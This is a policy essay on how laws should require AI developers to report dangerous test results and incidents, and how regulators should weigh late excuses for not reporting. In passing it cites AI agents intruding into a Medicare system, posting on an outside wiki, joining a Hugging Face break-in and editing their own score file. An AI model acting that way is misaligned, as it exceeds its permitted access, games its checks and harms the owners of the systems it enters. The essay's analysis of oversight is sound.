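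Their test is weak because a developer has to guess what officials don't know. A published list, like the one in Moran's bill, is clearer but will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Adding a general clause for other serious findings would cover more but would lead to some argument about the clause.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework with a narrower reporting duty. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", according to the text reproduced in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology. The test result would fall outside that duty because the company has not released the model. However, OpenAI also proposed periodic outside assessments that would cover powerful models in internal use.

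Khan points out another gap in incident reporting. Once a developer lets anyone download a model, it can't observe what people do with it, so it may never learn of an incident. A duty based on test results avoids much of this problem, because the developer can test the model before it releases it.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold might settle the argument between the two engineers, but it would have to specify the number of runs and the tools and time the model gets, and count every run. Suppose the law required a report whenever a model succeeded in at least 3 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still have a 38% chance of succeeding in 2 or fewer, and the developer would not have to report it. If the developer could run the test twice and rely on the lower score, the chance of avoiding a report would rise to 62%.

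It also helps to set the reporting threshold well below the level that anyone considers intolerable, because officials who hear about a test result at 30% have time to act before it reaches 80%. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends such a buffer for an imagined government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Reports in that plan go from technical staff to the project's leaders, so it isn't a model statute, but the same reasoning applies to reports to regulators.

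Hastings-Woodhouse would also combine three triggers, so that a report could come due at a regular interval, when a model shows a listed ability, or when "effective compute" has grown by a set factor. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so this last trigger would work even if staff disagreed about every test result. The companies' policies, as she described them in 2025, called for new tests when effective compute had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. Over a 64-fold increase, those factors would produce six, three and two rounds of testing respectively.

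Judgement-based wording avoids false precision, but its meaning can take years to settle. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. She expects similar disputes over "critical safety incident" and "dangerous model behavior", and thinks the definition will decide whether officials receive reports of real events, irrelevant ones or none at all. The chemical rule suggests that a legislature needn't wait for perfect wording, since its vague phrase about substantial risk has applied since 1977 despite long disputes over what it covers.

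### Determination or reasonable belief

A deadline that runs from the company's determination is easy to compute, but it lets the company set the date, as with car defects. The SEC's ban on unreasonable delay would stop the panel from waiting until June, but it would not help if the panel met promptly and reached the wrong conclusion.

A reasonable-belief standard removes some of that control but leaves open whose belief counts. If an AI regulator followed EPA and counted what any qualified employee knows, the worried engineer's view would matter from 1 February, even if her manager disagreed. One nervous employee could then trigger a report, but only if her belief was reasonable. Disagreement among qualified staff who have seen the logs about whether a model is dangerous is fairly good evidence that a reasonable person could think it is.

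### A short notice and a fuller report

The case for waiting is much weaker if the initial report can be short. The developer could write on 3 February that an unreleased model had completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs with safeguards off, that its staff disagreed about how significant this was, and that it would repeat the test on a harder network by the end of the month. Such a report takes an hour to write and doesn't commit the company to either engineer's view.

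Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where a rapid full report would interfere with containing the problem, with the full report to follow once the company had dealt with the event or when officials asked for it. They think many events, including the Hugging Face break-in, could allow more relaxed deadlines than emergencies that need the police. The full report could then cover details that a notice can't, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the model had and whether there had been earlier warnings.

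A short notice is useful only if a second report follows, and the state laws don't require one. They could solve this by setting a fixed date for the second report and allowing it to state that the investigation is unfinished. The EU comes close by requiring updates every four weeks, but only for incidents, not test results.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues warned that companies might test less if they had to disclose what they found. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examined that problem with a mathematical model in which each company sells a product without knowing how much harm it will cause, but can pay to find out. Buyers know the average harm across products, but not how much harm a particular product will cause or whether its maker has tested it.

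If disclosure is compulsory, silence means the company hasn't tested, so buyers assume average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, companies reveal good results and hide bad ones. Buyers then become more suspicious of silent companies, but they can't tell which ones are hiding a bad result and which never tested.

A simplified example shows the effect on testing. Suppose an AI model sells for 100 if its developer shows that it is safe, 40 if the developer shows that it is dangerous and 82 if nobody has tested it, and that there is a 30% chance of danger. The value of a test to the developer is its expected revenue with the test minus the 82 it would get without one:

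- with compulsory disclosure, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 82 = 0;
- with freedom to hide a bad result, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 82 − 82 = 12.6.

If the test costs 10, the developer will run it only if it may hide a bad result.

The second figure assumes that buyers conclude nothing from a developer's silence. If they distrust silence, testing becomes more valuable, because an untested model also loses value and only a good result can restore the price. For instance, if half of all developers test, a model whose developer says nothing is worth about 72, and a test is worth about 19. If buyers assume that every silent developer is hiding a danger, the model is worth 40 and the test 42.

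The example is exaggerated in one respect. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a test keeps some value under compulsory disclosure, because a company that knows the harm can choose a better price. The value is still lower than under voluntary disclosure, so companies test less. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule could be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the additional good news helps buyers more than the hidden bad news hurts them.

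That gain means little to an AI regulator, who needs the bad news most. In the example, the developer would test because it could hide bad results, but officials would never see the 30% of results that should worry them. The developer would know about them and might add safeguards. The economic model leaves out this benefit of secret testing because its companies can't use what they learn to make the product safer.

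The deterrent should also be weaker when reports are confidential, because buyers don't see them and the price doesn't fall to 40. The developer may still fear that officials will delay the release. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since people who want to fix software flaws will pay for an AI that can find them. DuPont was still collecting tap water samples in the 1980s, years after the chemical reporting duty began, though one company's conduct proves little. The AI duties are too new to have produced evidence either way. Developers are probably more likely to test less hard than to stop testing.

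### Minimum tests, periodic reports and liability

The law could also require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be better if government could perfectly regulate testing, but they doubt that officials know enough to do so. They note that American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. A rule that required ten runs on a named network would similarly leave untested what the model could do with better tools.

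Minimum tests are still worth having. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and nothing prescribes what the assessment must contain, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Requiring minimum tests removes the option of doing nothing. It can't ensure that testers try hard, so the EU's vaguer demand for state-of-the-art methods is a useful addition.

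Periodic reports weaken the link between finding something and having to report it. If a report is due every quarter anyway, a developer doesn't create the duty by running a test. Arnold and Llerena also cite METR's argument that a regular schedule reduces the pressure to rush assessments just before a release.

Such reports would work best if they had to list every dangerous-capability evaluation run in the period, or state that there were none. Officials could then tell a developer that hadn't tested from one that was hiding a result, which the buyers in the economic model can't do. To conceal the 3-in-10 result, the company would have to lie in writing. The state summaries don't have to include such a list. A quarterly schedule also needs a separate requirement to report alarming results urgently.

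Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers expect compensation and stop caring about the risk. In the example, buyers would always pay 100, and the developer would owe 60 in compensation if the model proved dangerous. If safeguards costing 20 would prevent the harm, adding them to every model would cost more than the average compensation of 18, but adding them only after a bad test would save 40 in 30% of cases. The test is therefore worth 12, whether or not the developer must disclose the result.

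The original problem returns under a negligence rule, where a company pays for harm only if it took too little care. If the company was careful, buyers bear the risk, so a bad test result still lowers the price.

Strict liability works less well for catastrophes, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. It may also make companies more afraid to record a finding, a fear that Kolt and colleagues aim to ease with their proposed liability protection. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" in its proposal, but Khan objects that the proposal doesn't specify what standard of care would apply, who could sue, or whether following the rules would be a defence or only evidence of care. A compromise would be to let claimants sue over the harm but bar them from using the report itself as evidence.

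Kolt and colleagues, like Arnold and Llerena, also suggest removing companies' names from some reports. This would spare a developer embarrassment over problems it found by testing carefully. But anonymity offers little protection in a field that Khan estimates has roughly five leading developers, and an official who doesn't know whose model it was can't ask follow-up questions. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues also suggest having developers pay a deposit and earn it back by taking part in good faith.

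### Too many reports and too few readers

A broad trigger with heavy penalties encourages companies to report everything. Under Moran's bill, the possible penalty for not reporting would grow every day, while a needless report would require little more than the time to write it. The state laws, with their narrow definition and small penalties, are more likely to produce too few reports.

Suppose that developers together run 1,000 tests in a quarter and that 10 reveal a real danger. A broad trigger catches all 10, along with 5% of the harmless results, so officials receive about 60 reports, one in six of which concerns a real danger. A stricter trigger catches only 1% of the harmless results but misses 3 of the dangers, so officials receive about 17 reports. Because so few companies are involved, even the broad trigger produces only about one report per working day, which a small expert team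 could manage. For AI, missing a danger therefore looks worse than reporting harmless results, provided that such a team exists.

Officials have often been slow to use information they already had, as with the trooper's report on GM's airbags and OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Urgent reports need their own route. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 for intelligence about grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

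Hiring experts is harder than setting up a fast channel for reports. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release, and a draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the center. Khan thinks the real limits would be shortages of secure computing facilities and of specialists, whom industry can pay more. If CAISI missed its deadline, the proposal would let the developer release the model anyway, so the check would be less reliable when the agency was busy. A reporting law should not likewise treat a regulator's failure to answer a report as approval. New York has dealt with part of the cost by making large developers pay the operating expenses of the office that receives their reports, according to the law's text from the New York State Senate.

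A report may also reach an agency that can't do much with it. Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the cost lies in producing the information, so once a company has done that, governments should pass it to whoever can act on it, including allies. They note that the EU's AI Act allows such sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements. New York's office may forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other public bodies. California's law, in AGORA's copy, says officials may send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but doesn't mention the summaries. If the 3-in-10 result reached both states in a summary, New York could pass it to federal experts, while California might not be allowed to.

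## Whether a later explanation should excuse non-disclosure

A company that misses a reporting deadline usually offers a reason, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give it. Companies in the AI cases and the older cases gave seven main explanations: they did not know, they were still investigating, they had judged the finding minor or classed it differently, officials already knew, disclosure would have been dangerous, the rule was unclear, or their lawyers had advised against reporting. Any of these can be true, but a company can also come up with any of them after someone discovers that it failed to report.

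### Four legal effects

An explanation can be a full defence, so the company pays no penalty even if it never wrote the reason down. Under the chemical rule, for example, a company doesn't have to report a finding if it knows EPA already has it.

The law also sometimes accepts a reason only if it was recorded at the time. For example, a public company that withholds news of a cyber incident on security grounds has no defence without the Attorney General's prior approval, however good its reason.

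A reason may instead lower the penalty without removing the violation. Under EPA's penalty policy, a company pays less if it can show that its silence did not disrupt the agency's work. Finally, a reason may have no effect, as with GM's civil penalty.

The older laws don't agree on which effect each explanation should have. For AI, the following would be a reasonable starting point:

| Explanation | Evidence that would make it credible | Suggested effect |
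|---|---|---|
| We did not know | Logs showing that monitoring worked and that no qualified employee saw the finding | Full defence, unless the company should have known |
| We were still investigating | An important fact that the company learned shortly before it reported | Lower penalty |
| We judged it minor or classed it differently | A dated note of the judgement, and conduct that matched it | Defence only with a contemporaneous record |
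| Officials already knew | An earlier report containing substantially the same finding | Full defence |
| Disclosure would have been dangerous | An official's approval before the deadline | Defence only with a contemporaneous record; none for confidential reports |
| The rule was unclear | Published guidance that supported the company's reading, or a question it put to the regulator | Full defence if the company could not have known what the rule meant; otherwise a lower penalty |
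| Our lawyers advised against it | The written advice and the facts the lawyers had | Lower penalty |

### Ignorance and unfinished investigations

Real ignorance is a good excuse, because a company can't report what nobody there has seen. But regulators don't accept it just because senior managers were unaware. EPA treats a company as knowing what any suitably qualified employee has learned, and the Irish data regulator measured Twitter's delay from when it should have known about its breach.

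Logs can show whether a monitoring tool raised an alert, who opened it and what they did next. If a company never switched on the tool, or let alerts pile up unread, its ignorance is its own fault and should not excuse its failure to report.

When a company says it delayed reporting because it was still investigating, an official can compare what it knew when it could first have reported with what it knew when it did. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI's August file already held everything in its September email, the 29-day delay added nothing to what Australia was told. If investigators had spent those weeks checking whether the agent had reached patient records, the delay would be easier to understand, though OpenAI could still have said in August that it was checking.

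The older cases give little support for treating a later explanation as a complete defence. EU privacy law lets companies report facts in stages, and NHTSA barred GM from delaying recall meetings until it understood a defect. FDA took no action against AveXis for waiting, but it never accepted the unfinished investigation as a good reason to wait. A careful investigation could reasonably lower the penalty, because it suggests that the company was not trying to hide the finding.

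### Minor findings and other labels

GM classed its ignition fault as an inconvenience, DuPont called its data on babies confirmatory, and OpenAI treated the German wiki as a research matter. A regulator can't avoid explanations like these, because any materiality test requires the company to make a judgement. But the regulator can require the company to make that judgement before the deadline and write it down.

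The company's conduct may contradict the label it gave an event. If a developer calls an event trivial but restricted the model that evening and summoned its directors, some of its people plainly thought otherwise. Officials can also check whether the company uses the label the same way in ordinary cases. Uber called its payment to hackers a bug bounty, but paid them ten times the programme's normal maximum.

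The judgement should also have been reasonable. GM's engineers seem to have believed their label, but the label was still a bad error. If sincerity were enough, companies whose engineers asked the fewest questions would have the best defence. SB 53's exception for statements that were both honest and reasonable sets the right two conditions, and a law could apply them to recorded decisions not to report.

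### Information officials already had, and dangerous disclosures

The claim that officials already knew is the easiest to check, because the regulator can look in its own files. It doesn't matter much when the company first thought of this defence, since the earlier report is dated. But that report has to contain the finding, or something very close to it. OpenAI's earlier publications on agents misusing the internet would not meet this requirement for the German wiki.

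Clues that officials overlooked are different from a report by the company. The clues NHTSA missed did not reduce GM's penalty. GM still knew things the agency didn't, and it had a duty to report them.

The danger of disclosing a finding can justify keeping it from the public, for example when a model has found an unfixed flaw in hospital software. It seldom justifies keeping the finding from a regulator with secure systems. A company that believes even a confidential report would be risky can call the regulator and ask how to send it.

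### Legal advice

A company that consulted a lawyer before deciding has shown some care, but the advice is reliable only if the lawyer had accurate facts. A lawyer advised Uber's security chief that the incident could be treated as a bug bounty, but the signed agreement contained a false statement, and a jury convicted him.

A company that wants credit for following legal advice should have to produce that advice and what it told its lawyers. Communications with lawyers are normally confidential, but American courts generally require a party that relies on legal advice as a defence to give up that confidentiality. If a developer says its lawyers approved its silence but refuses to show what they wrote, an official should give the explanation no weight.

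Legal advice should not be a full defence, because a company could then protect itself by finding one lawyer willing to say it need not report. The advice matters mainly as evidence of whether the company meant to break the rule, which affects the penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, careful but mistaken advice might rule out a fine by showing that the company broke the rule neither intentionally nor negligently.

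### Fair notice

The best argument for leniency is that a company should be able to find out what the law requires before officials punish it. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court considered a rule on disposing of transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The court accepted that EPA's reading of the rule was permissible, but threw out the finding of a violation and the $25,000 fine because a company reading the rule and EPA's public statements in good faith could not have identified that reading with reasonable certainty.

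Four years earlier, in *Rollins*, the same court let a company's violation stand but held that the $25,000 penalty was improper because the company had not had adequate notice (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter, 1991). The judges found the EPA regulation on decontamination confusing and thought the company's reading was less strained than the agency's, but they still deferred to EPA. The company had not argued that due process, the constitutional basis for fair notice, protected it from liability. An unclear rule can therefore be a full defence or only reduce the penalty, depending partly on what the company argues.

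Fair notice can make enforcement harder for regulators. Mintz (2016), in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity*, writes that ambiguity in a rule can prevent EPA from enforcing it at all, or weaken the agency's position in settlement negotiations, at a time when its budget and staff are already historically low. AI agencies are likely to have similar trouble, since their laws are new and they have few experts. They could reduce the ambiguity by publishing worked examples, such as one showing whether a model that edits its own score file has used a "deceptive technique".

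A company can also claim to have been confused when it wasn't. The Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2023) concerned two pharmacy businesses, SuperValu and Safeway, that had to bill government health programmes no more than their "usual and customary" prices. People suing on the government's behalf said the companies reported their full retail prices although most cash customers paid less for many drugs. According to their evidence, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug but reported prices as high as $108. SuperValu executives described their discount scheme in emails as a "stealthy approach".

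The companies answered that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable business could have read it to mean the retail price. Lower courts accepted this defense regardless of what the companies had actually believed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it, reasoning that a company might be excused for its own honest misreading but not for a mistake that somebody else might have made. The justices compared the phrase to a road sign that tells drivers to keep to reasonable speeds. If a police officer has warned a driver not to exceed 50 miles an hour, the driver can't defend driving at 80 by saying that another driver might have understood the sign differently.

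This tactic seems to have been common. TAF, a group that supports whistleblowers, says in *Supreme Court Rejects Post Hoc “Objective Reasonableness” Standard* that defence lawyers often relied on unclear regulations even when there was evidence their clients knew they were doing wrong. The group has an interest in such lawsuits, but the lower courts' rulings show that the argument could succeed.

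The justices did not decide what SuperValu and Safeway had believed. They were also interpreting the False Claims Act, which punishes people who "knowingly" submit false claims. Many reporting duties apply whether or not the company knew it was breaking them, so its beliefs might affect only the penalty. Still, the same approach would be useful in assessing OpenAI's statement that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. An investigator would want to know what OpenAI's staff thought the rules required in July and August 2026, and could give less attention to how a lawyer might read them later.

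### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easy to predict. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than people who had not been told. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

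OpenAI said that, in hindsight, some warnings before the Hugging Face break-in could have led to an earlier response. It has a point about hindsight. If a company's monitoring tools raise 200 alerts in a month and one precedes a break-in, investigators will go straight to that alert. It will look like an obvious warning to them, even though the staff on duty had to pick it out from 199 others.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts have found ways to limit hindsight bias, for instance by deferring to business decisions or by judging conduct against standards that existed beforehand. An AI regulator could similarly judge a developer against its own safety framework and test plan. It could also give independent engineers a batch of 20 alerts, including the one that mattered, without telling them what happened next. If most of them rank that alert among the two or three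 most serious, the company can't credibly claim that it looks serious only in hindsight.

The excuse that a danger was obvious only in hindsight is weaker when a developer has withheld an evaluation result. A developer whose model breaks into a mock network knows that on the day of the test, without having to predict anything. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat an event as minor because it ended well, such as when a firewall happens to stop a model from reaching a hospital.

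### Companies that come forward

A harsh rule can also punish the wrong companies. Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion without OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had expected a heavy fine for reporting late, it would have had a reason to say nothing.

Suppose officials discover one in ten hidden results and fine the company $10 million each time. Hiding a result then costs a company $1 million on average. If the fine for reporting late is $2 million, a company that has already missed the deadline saves money by staying silent. The fine for a late but voluntary report would have to be below $1 million to make reporting worthwhile, and lower still if the report might delay a profitable release.

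However, a very small fine makes it cheap to miss the deadline. A fine that starts low and rises every week, but stays below the expected cost of concealment, would help with both problems because the company would always save money by reporting sooner. Raising the chance of discovery would also help. If officials found half of all hidden results, they could charge more for late reports without giving companies a financial reason to stay silent.

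### The case against accepting later reasons

These arguments assume that an official can tell when a company is honest. The company usually holds the emails, logs and test records that would show whether it is telling the truth, and its employees may have agreed on an account by the time anyone asks. EPA needed a lawyer's documents from a separate lawsuit to learn what DuPont had found.

A company that explains its silence later can also choose its reason after seeing the outcome. Suppose each of the seven explanations has a 20% chance of fitting the known facts even though it played no part in the decision. If those chances are independent, the company has about a 79% chance of finding at least one that fits. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of what anybody thought at the time. The company needn't be lying, because employees who can't remember why they did nothing may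 sincerely settle on the most sensible reason available.

A company can benefit from delaying disclosure. FDA approved AveXis's drug before learning about the altered records, and Uber negotiated a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission while hiding its second breach. A developer might gain several months of sales from a model that officials would have wanted to examine. If a good explanation reduces the fine below what the company earned by waiting, the company profits from silence even when it is caught. Where officials can calculate that gain, the fine should be at least as large, unless the company had a full defence.

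### Holding a company to its original reason

American courts have long dealt with late explanations from government agencies. The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) arose after managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the SEC was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. But it refused to let them exchange the stock for shares in the new company, as other holders could, because it believed that earlier court decisions forbade managers to trade while a reorganisation was pending.

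The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid this. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the restriction anyway, since managers had so much control over the process. The Court would not consider whether this was a good reason, because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, and courts judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

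The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a dispute over the end of DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department ended the programme in September 2017 on the sole ground that it was illegal. Nine months later a new secretary added that it was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it. The majority refused to consider these additions. It said that late reasons make an agency harder to hold to account, may be no more than convenient positions for a lawsuit, and force everyone else to respond to reasons that keep changing. The problem was "the timing, not the speaker", so it didn't matter whether lawyers or officials had supplied the new reasons.

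Under the rule, an agency may either explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. The SEC took the second course after losing in 1943. It reconsidered, recast its reasoning and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* in 1947.

Something similar could work for AI developers. A company that had noted in February that its mock network was too simple could explain in June how the network differed from a real one. It could not switch to saying that officials already knew about the danger, unless they did. If it thought of a better reason in June, it could make a new decision and record it, but that decision would cover its silence only from June onwards.

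*Chenery* can't apply to companies unchanged. Agencies generally have to give reasons when they act, but a company with no duty to record its decision may have no original reason for a court to hold it to. The doctrine also rests partly on the separation of powers, because courts may not make a policy judgement that Congress gave to an agency. A developer has no such authority, and a court ultimately decides whether the law required a report.

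Even for public bodies, the rule has an exception. An appeals court will uphold a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reason for it. Likewise, a developer that hid a finding purely out of embarrassment has broken no reporting duty if the finding was never reportable. The *Chenery* approach is therefore best suited to cases in which the law depends on the company's judgement.

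### A good reason that appears too late

Sometimes a company later learns a fact that would have justified its silence. The Supreme Court faced the equivalent problem in employment law in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co* (1995). Christine McKennon, who was 62, lost her job after about 30 years with the newspaper company and sued for age discrimination. While preparing its defence, the company learned that she had copied confidential financial documents and shown them to her husband. It said it would have dismissed her at once if it had known.

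The Supreme Court assumed for its ruling that age had been the only reason for the dismissal and that the copying was serious enough to justify dismissing her. It held unanimously that the company was still liable, because an employer can't have acted on a fact it did not know. But according to the Court's official summary, the company generally would not have to give her the job back or compensate her for future earnings, and her back pay would normally run only from the dismissal until the company discovered the copying. To get these limits, an employer must prove that it would actually have dismissed the employee for the misconduct alone.

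Suppose a similar rule applied to AI, and a developer owed a report on 1 March but stayed silent because it feared bad publicity. On 10 April its engineers discover that a fault in the test gave the model the network's password, so the break-in showed very little. A journalist reveals the result on 1 September. At $2 million a day, the maximum under Representative Moran's bill, the company would owe $368 million for 184 days. Stopping the count on 10 April would reduce this to $80 million for 40 days. To get this reduction, the company would have to show that the fault would have led it to leave the result unreported, perhaps by pointing to other tests it had thrown out for the same reason.

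The reduction should depend on a new fact. If the developer says in September that the mock network was too simple, it is making a new argument about something it knew in February, and it could have made that argument on time. Without this distinction, a developer could use *McKennon* to get a reduction for the kind of reason that *Chenery* excludes.

A developer arguably deserves less leniency than McKennon's employer received. Back pay compensates one person, and it would be odd to compensate her for wages she would soon have lost anyway. A fine is meant to deter, and officials went 40 days without a warning, whether or not it later proved false. The justices also recognised that employers might search an employee's past for something to use against her, though they thought courts could deter most abuse by awarding legal fees and imposing sanctions. A developer could similarly search an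 embarrassing test for flaws, which almost every test of a new model has.

### Recording a decision not to report

The simplest improvement to AI law would be to require companies to write a short, dated note whenever they decide that a possibly reportable finding does not need reporting. The note would record who decided, what they had seen, why they thought no report was due and what new fact would change their minds. The GDPR's breach records are a partial model, although the regulation doesn't specifically require companies to record their reasons for not reporting a breach.

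Something outside the company's control must trigger the duty to write the note. Otherwise, the company could avoid writing it by never formally considering the question. An employee's written concern would be a suitable trigger, as would an AI system passing any test on a list of dangerous abilities. Without a note, the company could not later claim that it had judged the finding minor, but it could still show that it didn't know about the finding or that officials had already received it.

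Notes can be false, as Uber's paperwork was, or so cautious that they reveal nothing, which was a likely result of GM's advice to avoid words like "defect". Spot checks would help. If a company had written 100 notes, 5 of which hid serious findings, an official who read 20 at random would have about a 68% chance of seeing at least one of them, though she would need the underlying logs to recognise that it hid something. To prevent anyone from rewriting a note undetected, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about the note's contents but no longer matches if they change.

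### Early notice and approved delay

If the law allows a short, confidential first notice, a company might send a vague sentence and later claim that officials knew everything. A notice that "a model showed unexpected behaviour in testing" should not protect a developer whose agents had spent two months posting on somebody else's website. EPA's requirement that the agency be "adequately informed" is a sensible test. For AI, it could mean that an official could tell from the notice what had happened, which model was involved and whether anyone outside the company was at risk.

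The best way to handle claims that telling the public would be dangerous is to require advance approval for a delay, as the rules for public companies' cyber disclosures do. If the regulator doesn't answer a request in time, the normal deadline should apply. If the model entered an agency's own systems, that agency should not decide the request alone.

The people whose systems a model has entered should be considered separately from the public. They may need to change passwords and preserve logs, so a delay that is reasonable for a public announcement could harm them. A regulator should approve keeping the information from them only when telling them would create a danger, for example if an attacker were still reading the organisation's email.

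### Credit for prompt self-correction

A company that misses a deadline and then reports voluntarily should pay a smaller penalty than one that stays silent until a journalist reveals the result. EPA's audit programme did something similar by setting fixed charges for overdue studies. A fixed discount, published in advance, would probably encourage more reports than a general promise to consider cooperation, because companies could work out how much they would save.

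A company should get the credit only if it sends a complete report before outsiders find the event and makes no false statements in the meantime. On timing alone, OpenAI's email to Australia would earn substantial credit. Its statement on the German wiki would earn none, because Reuters had published the story a day earlier. The Hugging Face disclosure falls between them, because the victim had already announced the attack but did not know whose agents were responsible.

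Companies could abuse the credit by staying silent until they hear that someone is about to expose them. Reporters usually ask for comment before publishing, and researchers may warn the company first, which gives it time to file a report that looks voluntary. A company claiming the credit should therefore have to disclose when it first learned that an outsider was asking about the event, and it should lose the credit if it reported after that.
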